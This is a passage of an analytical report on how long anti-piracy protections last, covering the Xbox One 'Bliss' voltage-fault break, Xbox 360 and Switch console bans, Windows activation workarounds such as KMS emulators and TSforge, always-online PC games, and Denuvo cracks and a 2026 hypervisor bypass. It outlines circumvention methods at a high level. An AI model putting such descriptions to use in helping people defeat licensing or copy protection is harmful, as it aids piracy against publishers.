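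Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, presented the first public break of that code in March 2026. "If we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything," he said, quoted in Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026). He used voltage faults, very short drops in a chip's power supply that can make the chip skip or garble an instruction. He couldn't observe the code running, so he inferred its progress from the chip's power use and other electrical signals.

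His attack, called Bliss, needs two faults during the same start-up. The first stops the processor from turning on its memory protection, and the second makes it run data that the attacker has supplied. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* gives each fault a success rate of about 1%, so the chance of both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000.

An attacker would need 10,000 restarts on average. If each took one second (an illustrative figure), the automatic restarts would take nearly three hours, which a patient owner could tolerate. Finding settings with even this success rate took millions of trials.

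A successful attacker can run any software and decrypt the console's firmware and games. Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update. But the attack works only on the 2013 model, and each console needs soldering and other changes to its circuit board. Microsoft had also strengthened later hardware. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a Microsoft presentation, lists protection against such faults among the features of the Xbox One X.

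Counting a lesser breach as defeat would give a shorter time. In 2024 two researchers released Collateral Damage, an exploit that gave owners control of the part of the system where apps run. De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* reports that one of them said this was not a jailbreak, because Microsoft's own developer mode gave the same access. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) records that Microsoft repaired the flaw and withdrew the app that the exploit used. Commenters in crtasm's forum thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, including one who had worked on Collateral Damage, said that people had extracted decrypted games before Gaasedelen's talk. If they are right, the secrecy of some games failed before the boot memory did. Even if the count stops at the 2024 exploit,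 the console lasted more than ten years.

### What else protected the Xbox One

Xbox Live supplemented the lock. A commenter in the same thread described how Microsoft could repair any flaw in the layers above the boot memory and then use Xbox Live to detect and exclude consoles without the repair, much as Sony did with the PlayStation 5 in October 2026. This reduced what anyone could gain from such a flaw.

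Some owners depended even more on Microsoft's servers. In July 2024, some early Xbox One consoles still running software from November 2018 or earlier could not update, and some of them could not play games at all. Microsoft had to change its servers to fix them, according to 3DTested's *Microsoft fixes Xbox One consoles that were effectively bricked*.

Updates can't explain why the boot memory lasted, though, because its code was the same in 2026 as when the console left the factory. An attacker could have studied it on a disconnected console that whole time. Microsoft's servers could only reduce what an attacker gained by breaking it.

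Sony's PlayStation 4 also came out in 2013, and its owners also risked losing online play if they jailbroke it. People considered it jailbroken by 2016, according to Kotaku's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*. (This is hard to reconcile with Chen's claim that the PlayStation 4 had also resisted piracy for nearly six years.) So having an online service was not enough to keep a console's software secure. But the PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One by two to one, so more people could use a successful attack on it. The attacks also exploited software that ran after start-up, which Sony could repair. Prado found no widely documented public break of the PlayStation 4's start-up hardware, which suggests that Microsoft was not the only company able to build durable start-up hardware.

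Microsoft had also given hobbyists less reason to attack. Since 2016, owners have been able to install their own apps and emulators in a developer mode, which is what many people want from a jailbreak. Modern Vintage Gamer, a YouTuber cited by Kotaku, argues that this probably removed much of the motivation, and Tsang sees developer mode as a deliberate compromise to delay attacks.

The argument is plausible for the years after 2016, but it doesn't explain the first two years, when the Xbox One had no developer mode. It also applies less to pirates, because developer mode never let them decrypt games. For most of the console's life, skilled attackers who didn't care about piracy had little to gain from hacking it, and nobody can tell how much sooner it would have been hacked if more of them had tried.

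### Times to break

These five cases are enough to refute a universal claim about how long local locks last. The Xbox One's lock kept its lowest layer secure for over a decade even though owners had full physical access to the console, while the Nvidia limiter, a signed, multi-part lock, failed within weeks. We can't estimate the typical lifetime of a local lock from these cases, because they aren't a random sample of locked devices.

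Writers tend to cover devices that somebody has broken, and leaving out the unbroken ones makes local locks look weaker than they are. The Xbox One S and X, for example, have not been broken at the boot-memory level, so we know only the minimum time their locks have held, which grows every year. Suppose three devices are broken after one, two and three years, and three others are still secure after ten. The average for the broken devices is two years, but the average for all six is at least six.

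Other gaps in the record can make locks seem to have held longer than they did. Prado covers only representative and popular exploits, so an earlier, less famous break could shorten some of the times below. Attackers may also keep a flaw secret, which matters little for games but a good deal for equipment that governments want.

In all five cases, the maker could not fully repair the devices it had already sold. This is also partly a result of how the cases were selected, since flaws that an update can fix, like those in the PlayStation 4, rarely become famous. The times run from each product's first sale and are approximate where the history gives only years.

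| Device | On sale | First public defeat | Weakness | Repair for devices already sold | Time to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox | 2001 | 2002 | Secret start-up code travelled unencrypted between chips | No | About a year at most |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | December 2010 | Sony reused a secret number in its signatures | No easy repair | About 4 years |
| Nintendo Switch, first version | 2017 | 2018 | Programming mistake in boot memory | No | About 1 year |
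| Nvidia limiter, RTX 3060 on Windows | 25 February 2021 | March 2021 | Nvidia signed and released a driver that lifted the limit | No, new cards only | Less than a month |
| Nvidia limiter, full removal on most cards | 25 February 2021 (first card) | 7 May 2022 | Mining software got around the limiter | Owners could keep their old drivers | 14 months |
| Xbox One, 2013 model | 22 November 2013 | March 2026 | Voltage faults during start-up | No | Over 12 years |

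## Console bans: the same machine online and offline

A modified console that goes online, like the Xbox 360s that Microsoft banned in 2009, has a broken local lock and a working server check. Comparing the two on one machine removes many of the differences between products, such as the designers' skill and the number of attackers. However, the lock protects game sales while a ban protects an online service, so a ban can succeed without making the lock more effective.

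### How owners modified the Xbox 360

Microsoft launched the Xbox 360 in 2005 with a main processor that ran only signed software. An exact copy of a game includes the original's signature, so checking the signature doesn't distinguish the two. The console relied on its disc drive to examine the disc and report whether it was an original. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus*, an article on console piracy, Microsoft used off-the-shelf drives with unencrypted firmware. The drive was the weak point, and owners installed altered firmware that reported copies as originals. Some shops openly installed it for about $100, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft Barring Modded Consoles from Xbox Live*.

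The altered drive let people play copied games but not run their own programs. The main processor still ran Microsoft's software, which could examine the drive and report the results to Microsoft. An owner who controlled the processor could have falsified those results, but few could do that in the console's early years.

Some owners modified their consoles for reasons other than copying games. Most publishers locked their games to one region, and Jenkins (2007) noted that many people, particularly in Europe, modified their consoles to play games from any country.

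### The ban waves

Microsoft confirmed the first Xbox 360 bans in May 2007. Its statement limited Xbox Live to "genuine, unmodified" consoles, which excluded both pirates and people who played imported games. The ban applied to the console, not the owner's account, as techpartner.news reported, so the owner could still sign in from another machine.

Some owners of the original Xbox had already hidden modifications from Xbox Live by fitting a physical switch that turned the modified features off before they went online, according to GamesIndustry.biz. Xbox 360 owners tried to hide theirs with drive firmware designed to be harder to detect, but posts on a modification forum suggested that Microsoft was still detecting them.

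A second wave of bans followed in November 2008, when Xbox Live had more than 14 million members. In *Recent Xbox Live bans done to retain 'health of the video game* (Burg, 2008), Microsoft spokesman Larry Hryb said the company had acted against "a small percentage" of consoles. Microsoft also warned that anyone who modified a console to play copied games would lose access permanently.

In 2009 Microsoft banned some consoles around the release of *Halo 3: ODST* and then many more in November, around the release of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. Pirated copies of *Modern Warfare 2* were circulating before its official release. *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009) reports that Microsoft again spoke of "a small percentage", this time of more than 20 million members, and refused to give The Register an exact number.

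Estimates of the number of banned consoles varied widely. Game Developer (2009) cited media reports of 600,000 or more, while Kotaku cited one million, a figure from the magazine InformationWeek. MTLR's *Microsoft Bans ‘Modded’ XBoxes from XBox Live* (2009) quotes Abington IP, a law firm that hoped to challenge the bans, which wrote of tens of thousands. The two larger figures come to 3% and 5% of the 20 million members. All three estimates fit Microsoft's "small percentage", but none has a known basis. The percentages also compare consoles with members, and several members in one household may share a console.

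### What a banned Xbox 360 lost and kept

A banned console could still play copied discs, but it lost more than access to Xbox Live, contrary to early reports. Digital Trends' *Potential Fix for Banned Xbox 360s* reported that owners could no longer install games on the hard drive or play media from a PC on the console, and that the ban corrupted saved games and player profiles used on the machine. None of these features needed Xbox Live, so the console itself must have been enforcing those parts of the ban.

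Banned consoles kept some resale value. eWeek's *Banned Xbox 360 Consoles Find Home on eBay, Craigslist* found hundreds of modified consoles for sale in large American cities, mostly at $150 to $200 including games and controllers. Some sellers recommended the banned ones for young children or for adults who didn't want to play online. On eBay, bids for banned consoles started as low as $10 and fixed prices at around $70.

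These sales made it cheaper to own two consoles, an unmodified one for online play and a banned one for copied games. Suppose a player values the online service at $300 and copied games at $100 (both invented figures). If the player already owns an unmodified console, using only that is worth $300. Adding a banned console at $70 brings the total to

300 + 100 − 70 = $330,

with no risk of a further ban, provided the modified console never goes online. At $150 the second console would not be worth buying. So a ban could deter an owner with one console while making offline copying cheaper for someone else.

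### How Microsoft detected modifications

Microsoft never published its methods, and outsiders worked out only some of them. *How the Xbox 360 knows if your hard-drive is genuine* (Eaton, 2023) describes one signal the console sent. An official 20-gigabyte hard drive cost $99 in 2005, and some owners made cheaper drives pass as official by copying the identity of a real one. The console included the drive's identity in its answer to a periodic security challenge from Microsoft. Microsoft could therefore notice when many consoles reported the same drive, even though each console had accepted its drive as genuine.

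For the 2009 bans, Digital Trends cited unnamed sources who said that Microsoft looked for altered disc-drive firmware. TechRadar's *Microsoft bans modified Xbox users from playing* reported that in 2008 some owners said Microsoft had banned them even though they had disconnected the network cable before playing copied games. If so, the console either kept a record of the games and sent it later, or reported that the drive had been altered. The second explanation is simpler, because the drive stays altered whichever game the owner plays.

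Microsoft's secrecy made it harder for owners of modified consoles to work out how they had been caught. The Escapist's *Microsoft Bans up to One Million Xbox Live Accounts* described the November 2009 bans as the latest of the company's annual sweeps, in which it compiled a list of modified consoles and then banned them. An owner who loses access months after a mistake can't easily tell which mistake it was. One reader of Hackaday (2009) had checked every copied game carefully since being banned the year before, but Microsoft banned the reader again. The reader didn't know whether they had slipped up or Microsoft had added a new check.

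The drawback was that modified consoles stayed online between sweeps. If Microsoft had banned consoles only once a year, and people had modified theirs at random times, the average modified console would have had six months online before its first sweep. Some owners told The Escapist's sources that they turned their modification chips off for November, preferring a month without pirated games to a permanent ban.

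Nobody outside Microsoft can calculate what share of the modified consoles on Xbox Live it caught. Banning 800,000 modified consoles would mean it caught 80% if one million were using the service, but only 20% if four million were. Digital Trends reported that some owners of modified consoles could still connect in November 2009, so the rate was below 100%. Neither total includes modified consoles that never went online, which escaped the server check completely.

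Ban counts also don't measure how many people were affected. The Hackaday reader received two bans, while a single ban can affect a whole family that shares a modified console.

### Borrowed identities

A console ban applies to the identity the console presents. An owner with full control of an unbanned console may be able to copy its device key into a banned one, which then appears unbanned. Xbox 360 hobbyists traded keys from unbanned consoles, but no reliable figures show how many bans this undid. The altered disc drive was not enough to do this, because the buyer also had to replace the key in the banned console. Later attacks that took over the main processor made swapping keys more practical.

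A maker can respond by checking whether the same identity appears in two places. A copied key is easier to detect when many buyers share it than when only one uses it, which limits how many consoles can use each key. But banning a shared key also bans the console it came from, whose current owner may know nothing about the copying.

Owners of Nintendo's 3DS handheld console similarly took the identifying data from one game card and used it with other games. Nintendo tried to prevent this on its next console, the Switch.

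### Nintendo's tickets and certificates

In 2018, soon after attackers defeated the first Switch's secure boot, a hacker known as SciresM published an analysis of what happens when a Switch tries to go online. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Switch Piracy is "Unstoppable"* summarises the steps.

The console first asks Nintendo for a token, a short-lived pass that lets the device go online. Its request includes a unique certificate that Nintendo installed at the factory. The 3DS had no such certificate, so Nintendo could not tell which 3DS had sent a request. After the player signs in, the console asks for a second token for the game, and Nintendo checks where that game came from.

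A downloaded game comes with a ticket. In simplified form, it is

*T* = Sign(*sk*, (*g*, *d*, *a*)),

where *g* is the game, *d* is the console that bought it, *a* is the buyer's account and *sk* is Nintendo's private key. Nintendo can verify the signature and compare *d* and *a* with the console and account making the request. If a player copies the game to another console, the ticket still names the first one. The player can't change the name without invalidating the signature.

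This is a stronger test than relying on a console's own report of whether it has been modified. Microsoft's method relied on its own software still running on the Xbox 360. Nintendo's would work even if the owner controlled every program on the Switch, because the owner has to supply a signature that only Nintendo can make. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *New security measure from Nintendo 'perfectly prevents' digital piracy on the Switch*, SciresM concluded that anyone who went online with a pirated download would be banned immediately, and urged people not to try it.

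That headline overstates the finding. SciresM wrote that Nintendo could "perfectly detect" whether a player had bought a digital copy, not that it could prevent piracy. The analysis also didn't show how Nintendo acts on the data the console sends. The second token covers only the game the player takes online. A player who used copied games offline and then went online with a purchased one would have a valid ticket for the purchased game, so Nintendo would need other evidence to catch them. KitGuru wrote at the time that the system should protect online games from cheats but that offline piracy might be inevitable.

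Physical cards have certificates too, but a copied card has the same certificate as the original, so a ban can affect the wrong person. Game Developer explained that Nintendo can ban a card from online play if someone uses a copy of it online. Whoever later buys the original second-hand then can't use it online.

### The Switch 2

In May 2025, shortly before the Switch 2 went on sale, Nintendo changed its user agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that the new terms gave the company the right to disable a console remotely if it contained pirated games or modifications. Disabling a console would go further than a ban, because the owner couldn't play purchased games offline either.

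The bans that followed were narrower. Nintendo imposed them on owners who had used the MIG, a cartridge for playing copied games, although some said they had copied only their own games (Tom's Hardware, *After just 12 days, Nintendo is already nuking Switch 2 console accounts*). According to Notebookcheck, they lost cloud backups of their saved games as well as online play and the shop. BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles, Turning Them Into* reported that restoring the factory settings didn't lift the ban. Nintendo keeps the list of banned consoles on its servers, so erasing a console doesn't change the list.

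A Switch 2 owner loses more from a ban than an Xbox 360 owner did in 2009, because more of the product now comes over the network. Notebookcheck's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 consoles despite owners avoiding pirated games* reports that a banned console can't redownload its owner's digital purchases or use Game-Key Cards. This gives Nintendo a stronger deterrent, but it also makes a mistaken ban worse for the owner.

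### Bans on the wrong people

Some owners complained in 2007 and again in 2009 that their unmodified consoles had been banned. Outsiders couldn't check these complaints, since a pirate would say the same thing. But Microsoft later had to back down over another set of wrongful bans, which it said affected only a "handful" of consoles, according to GamesIndustry.biz. Even a very accurate test can produce many errors when a maker applies it to every console. If it wrongly flags one unmodified console in 10,000, a sweep of 19 million unmodified consoles will ban 1,900 innocent owners. They would make up about 0.3% of 600,000 bans, so the maker could truthfully call its test more than 99% accurate.

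Nintendo's best-documented mistakes were the Switch 2 bans that it withdrew in September 2026. *Switch 2 Owners Are Getting Banned, and Nintendo Isn’t Saying Why* (Edwards, 2026) described reports from Asia, Europe and the United States, including at least 150 on the Chinese app RedNote. One owner had bought a new console from a large Japanese retailer two days earlier, and a support agent told them that illegal software was to blame. Other owners suspected subscription codes from unofficial sellers or a faulty test for the MIG cartridge.

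Nintendo's explanation remained informal. Edwards traced the story of a server error to owners' accounts of their conversations with support staff. GamesRadar+'s *Sudden wave of Switch 2 online bans reportedly caused by a Nintendo* reported that one owner had to call twice before an agent acknowledged the problem. The Chinese technology site 快科技's *任天堂香港求原谅！回应NS2误封风波* (2026) reported that Nintendo's Korean office had blamed a temporary system fault in an email, while its Hong Kong office only advised a customer to restart the console, update it and reconnect. A restart fixed the problem for many owners. Nintendo's headquarters had made no public statement by 7 September.

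On its support page for the error, Nintendo described the ban as permanent and offered no way to appeal. GamesRadar+ reported an earlier case in which support agents told an owner that Nintendo could not revoke permanent bans, but the company later moved to lift that owner's ban. Nintendo can evidently reverse a ban easily, because it only has to change a record on its own server, but the owner first has to get the attention of someone at the company.

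Bans also affect people who buy used products. Android Authority described a buyer who saved $50 on a second-hand Switch 2 and learned it was banned while setting it up at home. The previous owner had already been paid. Another owner bought used Switch games through Facebook Marketplace, and playing them triggered a ban on the console. Nintendo's support staff lifted the ban after confirming that someone had copied the game cards, according to CGMagazine's *Nintendo Switch 2 Console Gets Banned For Unknowingly Using “Copied” Games*.

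An older Xbox 360 case shows that a restriction is harder to undo when the maker stores it in the device. Microsoft once ran a rental programme and blocked consoles whose users stopped paying. Years after the programme closed, a repairer received a blocked console that still displayed a message about the debt. Tom's Hardware quoted an expert who said that the block was stored with the console's keys, and that Microsoft had written off the blocked consoles when the programme ended. Microsoft's latest update made consoles ignore the block, but each console stayed blocked until somebody installed the update, even though Microsoft had stopped collecting the debt.

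These cases also make ban counts harder to interpret. Nintendo's *Error Code* page lists fraudulent purchases and breaches of its community rules among the reasons for a permanent console ban. Even a complete count would mix pirates with people whose payments had failed Nintendo's checks, people who had misbehaved online, and people who had done nothing wrong.

### What the bans achieved

| Console | How owners played copied games | What the maker could check online | What still worked after a ban |
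|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | Altered firmware in the disc drive | Reports from Microsoft's own software; full methods undisclosed | Copied and purchased discs |
| Switch, first version | Flaw in start-up code | Console certificate, game tickets and card certificates | Offline play, including copied games |
| Switch 2 | Cartridge holding older Switch games | Undisclosed, but apparently includes card certificates | Offline play, without new downloads |

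Bans let console makers control who used their online services, and the server checks kept working after the local locks had failed. Microsoft banned many modified consoles from its online service in 2009, although their owners had beaten the disc check and Microsoft could not easily repair the drives. Nintendo could exclude a Switch even when it couldn't repair the console's start-up code.

It is harder to say how well the bans protected online play, because neither company published how much cheating there was or what share of online players had modified consoles before and after a ban. Microsoft needed new waves of bans in 2007, 2008 and 2009, which suggests that modified consoles kept returning or that each wave missed many of them. Nintendo's ticket check looks better in theory, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one outsider's analysis.

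Offline copying continued. In November 2009, after more than two years of bans, Digital Trends described the market for modifying the Xbox 360 as healthy and growing. Microsoft later introduced a new disc format with stronger checks, and GamesIndustry.biz reported that hackers claimed to have beaten that too. They had also developed devices that replaced the disc drive, and a new attack on the console itself that might let owners run their own programs.

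The bans may still have reduced copying by people who wanted to play online and could afford only one console. Nobody can measure this effect without knowing how many people would have modified their consoles if there had been no bans. The effect would also end once the maker banned a console, because its owner would lose nothing more by playing copied games on it and gain nothing by stopping. In 2009, Microsoft advised people with banned consoles to find another Xbox.

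## Online activation and expiring permits for software

Console makers design their own hardware, but PC software runs on a computer that somebody else built and that its owner fully controls. The owner can study the program, alter it, or alter the operating system underneath it. Publishers have therefore relied on servers since about 2000. Some used the server only to approve the software once, at installation, while others kept saved games or part of the game itself on it. Owners easily bypassed the one-time approval, but they had far more trouble replacing part of a game that they had never received.

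### Windows activation

Windows XP, which Microsoft released in October 2001, was the first version of Windows that most buyers had to activate. The computer sent Microsoft an identifier based on its product key and its hardware. If the key had not been used on too many machines, Microsoft's server approved the activation and Windows stored the approval. Windows did not need to contact Microsoft again unless the owner replaced much of the hardware.

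Large companies did not want to activate thousands of computers one by one, so Microsoft sold them volume keys that skipped activation. One of these keys leaked weeks before Windows XP went on sale, and anyone who entered it could run Windows XP without the server's approval. People were using an exemption Microsoft had built for its largest customers, so they did not need to defeat the server check. In 2002, Microsoft's first major update for Windows XP would not install on copies with the best-known leaked keys, but their owners could stay on the old version or find another key.

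With Windows Vista, Microsoft began giving volume customers expiring permits. A company could run its own licence server, called the Key Management Service, which gave each computer a 180-day permit. The computer tried to renew it every seven days. Companies did not have to connect every machine to Microsoft, but this also meant that customers controlled the server. Within about a month of Vista's release to businesses in November 2006, pirates were sharing a ready-to-run copy of a licence server.

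Programmers later wrote imitation servers. They could do this because the real server generated its responses using secrets stored in software that customers had, rather than a private key that only Microsoft held. Anyone who extracted those secrets could generate the same responses. Some imitations were small enough to run on the computer that needed the permit, so it could renew its own permit indefinitely.

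Other methods needed no server. One, called KMS38, moved the permit's end date from 180 days ahead to January 2038, the last date that a common 32-bit way of counting seconds can represent. In February 2025 a hobbyist group called Massgrave published TSforge, which works offline on every version of Windows since Windows 7. Windows keeps a protected record of its activation, and the group had learned to write false records that Windows accepted. Microsoft responded to KMS38 in November 2025 with an update that removed a component the method needed, but Massgrave's other methods continued to work.

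Microsoft has not enforced activation as strictly as it could. An unactivated copy of Windows 10 or 11 still runs, with a watermark on the screen and some settings locked. Microsoft can also hold businesses to their licenses through contracts and audits, which don't depend on the software. Two decades of Windows piracy therefore don't show how much piracy Microsoft's servers could have prevented.

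Stricter enforcement would also have made errors more harmful. In August 2007 Microsoft's servers reported genuine copies of Windows as counterfeit for most of a day, and Windows Vista switched off some features on the affected computers. Microsoft said fewer than 12,000 computers were affected and explained that staff had loaded unfinished software onto the live servers. It had designed the check to pass computers when the servers did not respond, so a complete outage would have done less harm than the incorrect results did.

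### Ubisoft's constant connection

Ubisoft went much further with *Assassin's Creed II* and *Silent Hunter 5*, which came out on PC in March 2010. Both games needed a constant internet connection, even for single-player play. If it failed, the game stopped until the connection returned. Ubisoft also stored saved games on its servers.

On the first weekend after *Assassin's Creed II* was released in Europe, some customers could not play because the servers refused connections. Ubisoft blamed an outside attack and said that 95% of players were unaffected. Browser designers had wanted to avoid this hard-fail problem, in which a failed server check locks out legitimate users.

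Pirates first tried emulating the server. As a player progressed through *Assassin's Creed II*, the game requested small pieces of data from Ubisoft's server and would not continue without them. Every player received the same data, so people with purchased copies could record and pool it for an imitation server to look up. Ubisoft could have made these recordings useless by having its server sign a new challenge each time, but owners could still have removed the signature check from the game.

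Around 21 April 2010, about seven weeks after the game's first release, a group called Skidrow published a full crack that removed the checks from the game, so players no longer needed an imitation server. An imitation server works without changing the program, but its builder has to know every answer the game might need. Removing a check instead requires finding every place where the program uses it and supplying any data that the server would have sent. In this case the data was small enough to copy.

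Ubisoft soon relaxed the requirement so that its games needed a connection only when they started. By 2012 it said its new PC games needed just one activation. Older titles still depended on its servers, and in February 2012 some customers temporarily lost access to games while Ubisoft moved those servers to a new site.

### SimCity and Diablo III

A publisher can require a constant connection without putting much of the game on its servers. In March 2013, Electronic Arts released *SimCity*, a city-building game by its studio Maxis that required such a connection. Too many buyers tried to connect, and for days many of them couldn't play. Electronic Arts added servers and temporarily disabled some features to reduce the load.

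Customers asked why a game they played alone needed a server. Lucy Bradshaw, the head of Maxis, replied that the servers did a significant share of the calculations and that an offline version would take a lot of engineering. An unnamed insider told the games site Rock Paper Shotgun that the servers did not simulate the cities. About a week after release, a hobbyist stopped the game from shutting down when it lost its connection, and the city kept running. The altered version couldn't save a city or exchange resources with neighbouring ones, because those features used the server. Maxis released an official offline mode in March 2014.

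*Diablo III*, which the American publisher Blizzard released on PC in May 2012, ran partly on Blizzard's server. The server determined which monsters appeared, how fights turned out and what treasure the player found, while the player's computer displayed the results. A pirate therefore gained very little by removing a check from the PC program. Hobbyists began writing an imitation server during the game's test period, but they had to reconstruct the rules from what they could observe, and their early versions reproduced only part of the game.

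This protection also inconvenienced buyers. Many could not log in on the first day, and even people who wanted to play alone needed a working connection. In 2013 Blizzard released console versions that could run offline, so the game did not inherently need a server. But those versions contained the code that Blizzard had left out of the PC program.

| Product | What the server supplied | How owners escaped | Time from release |
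|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP, volume copies | Nothing at activation | Leaked key | Before release |
| Windows Vista, volume copies | A 180-day permit | Copied licence server, later imitations | About a month |
| *Assassin's Creed II* | Permission, saved games and small pieces of mission data | Imitation server, then removal of the checks | About seven weeks for the full crack |
| *SimCity* | Saved games and links between cities | Altered program, without those features | About a week |
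| *Diablo III* on PC | Monsters, fights and treasure | Imitation servers that reproduced part of the game | No complete escape at release |

*Assassin's Creed II* held out longer than *SimCity*, so the results don't follow the order perfectly. The hobbyist who altered *SimCity* also achieved less than Skidrow did. Still, Electronic Arts' requirement of a constant connection did little to protect the part of *SimCity* that already ran on the buyer's computer.

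### How Denuvo uses one activation

Most publishers of single-player games don't want to run half of the game themselves, and many now buy protection from Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto. Denuvo's product dates from 2014. When a customer first starts a protected game, the game sends a description of the computer to Denuvo's server. The server returns a permit for that computer. Suppose *h* is the hardware description in the permit and *h*′ is the one the game measures later. The game runs only if

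*h*′ = *h*.

A game copied to another computer has the wrong value of *h* for that computer. The game can keep running offline on the original computer because the permit normally lasts until the hardware or software changes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*.

Denuvo's server therefore matters mainly at activation. After that, the protection depends on a local lock, and an owner who finds the comparison of *h*′ with *h* can remove it. Denuvo makes this difficult by scrambling parts of the game's code and repeating its checks while the game runs. How long a Denuvo game goes uncracked is thus mostly evidence of how well hiding code works, though journalists usually describe the product as online protection.

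The hardware test can also lock out paying customers. Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone* explains that Denuvo often allows only a limited number of changes before it locks a customer out for 24 hours. Some people playing *Pragmata* on Linux reached a five-machine limit without owning five machines, because Denuvo counted each new version of Proton, the software that lets Windows games run on Linux, as another computer.

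### Crack times from 2014 to 2025

Crackers needed about a month to defeat Denuvo after its launch in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*. An improved version then held for about a year and a half, and the main crackers almost gave up. By 2017 they were again cracking games on the day of release. Denuvo added another layer of scrambling around 2018, and cracks then took weeks or months until crackers caught up in 2019.

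From 2020 to 2025 most Denuvo games stayed uncracked. Apparently only two people were working on cracking them, first Empress and then voices38. Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* describes a steady fall in crack times, from months to weeks to days. This omits Denuvo's long recovery, which made a game released in 2021 much safer from cracking than one released in 2017.

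These numbers depend on the attackers as much as on the product. If one person does nearly all the work, a game may stay uncracked because that person is busy or doesn't like it. For example, the PC games site DSOGaming reported that voices38 cracked *Hogwarts Legacy* more than three years after its February 2023 release, but the work may not have taken that long.

### What a few weeks are worth

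A publisher may not need its lock to last for years. William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the largest PC games shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* summarises his sample.

Volckmann estimated how much a crack reduced a game's revenue by relying on what his abstract, as quoted by TweakTown, calls "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". If the date of a crack has nothing to do with how well a game would have sold, he could use the games still protected in a given week to estimate what the cracked ones would have earned without the crack. The comparison would be misleading if crackers chose the most popular games, because those would have sold better anyway.

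Some evidence supports this assumption. More expensive games and games with better user ratings did not fall faster than others, according to heise online's *Games*. But a cracker's interest may depend on something other than price or ratings. In *Crimson Desert's Denuvo protection has been cracked*, a DSOGaming writer guessed that voices38 cracked *007 First Light* in record time because the game appealed to them. That crack came after Volckmann's study, but earlier crackers may have chosen games the same way.

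Volckmann also had to estimate sales from Steam reviews and player counts, since publishers rarely release weekly figures. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that he found a crack in the first week cost about 20% of revenue and a crack after six weeks about 5%. It puts the average loss at 19%, while heise online's summary of his findings says that cracked games earned 15% less on average over the first twelve weeks, with a median of 20%.

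Suppose a game would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it. A crack in the first week would cost the publisher $10 million, and one after six weeks would cost $2.5 million. A lock that lasts six weeks therefore saves $7.5 million, or three quarters of what a lock that never failed would save.

Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that a crack makes almost no difference to revenue from three months after a game's release, and that Volckmann saw "little justification" for using Denuvo beyond that point. By this standard, Denuvo succeeded with most games from 2020 to 2025, including those cracked later. The result doesn't carry over to licences for data-centre chips, because the chips stay useful for years after the sale.

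### The 2026 bypass

In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a new kind of attack, with a working example for *Persona 5 Royal*. It used a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls what information the system gets about the hardware. HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates As Hackers Crack Denuvo* explains that when Denuvo requests the computer's identifying details, the hypervisor intercepts the request and returns the expected answer. The game still runs the test of *h*′ against *h* described earlier, but the attacker makes it measure the right *h*′.

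Tom's Hardware distinguishes this *bypass* from a *crack*, which alters the game's code to disable or remove the protection. Crackers have to search each game for its hidden checks, but others could adapt MKDev's method to one game after another. A group called DenuvOwO eventually released more than 60 games this way. Denuvo had spent years making its code hard to read, and the bypass made much of that work irrelevant.

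The bypass put its users at considerable risk. Early versions required them to turn off most of Windows' low-level security and give a pirate group's software complete control of the computer. Later versions left more of that security on, but users still had to trust the group. Many people preferred to wait for a crack by voices38, because it required none of this.

| Game | Released on PC | Bypass | Crack by voices38 |
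|---|---|---|---|
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | February 2023 | By the end of April 2026 | After more than three years |
| *Resident Evil Requiem* | 27 February 2026 | Within an hour | After about six weeks |
| *Crimson Desert* | March 2026 | Same day | After almost five months |

*Resident Evil Requiem* was therefore broken in either an hour or six weeks, depending on whether the bypass counts. By Volckmann's estimates, the earlier break could have cost the game around 15% of its revenue if the bypass attracted as many people as an ordinary crack. It probably attracted fewer, but nobody has published figures.

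Cracking a game did not always remove Denuvo from it. Tom's Hardware wrote that voices38 had "fully stripped" Denuvo from some games, but DSOGaming explained that Denuvo still runs in the background of these releases, although it no longer stops the player. In September 2026 another group, RUNE, removed both Denuvo and its extra layer of scrambling from *Assassin's Creed Mirage*, according to Tagliaferri's *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*.

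On 27 April 2026, a Reddit list of Denuvo games that nobody had cracked or bypassed reached zero. Techdirt notes that the list left out games that need a server connection, such as large online role-playing games, so it covered only games that could run entirely on the buyer's computer. The list therefore shows that pirates had beaten Denuvo's local checks, but not how well publishers did when they kept part of a game on their own servers.

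### The 14-day permits

At almost the same time, Andreh, a developer of the bypass, noticed that permits for some games from the publisher 2K now expired after 14 days. The games were *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. Once a permit expires, the game will not load until the player goes online for a new one, as VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM* reports.

Tom's Hardware wrote that the bypass could not imitate the exchange with Denuvo's server, so pirates would have to remove the new check with a full crack. But Notebookcheck expected the check to have no effect on pirates, because the bypass tricks Denuvo into accepting the computer.

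If Denuvo signs its permits with a private key, pirates can't produce a new one, and Tom's Hardware is right that they couldn't build a convincing imitation server. But the game still has to compare the permit's date with a clock, and a hypervisor already controls what information the game gets about the computer, perhaps including the time. Pirates might therefore keep an old permit working without imitating the server or removing the check, a possibility neither argument addresses. Whether this would work depends on where Denuvo gets the time and what else it tests, which the company has not explained.

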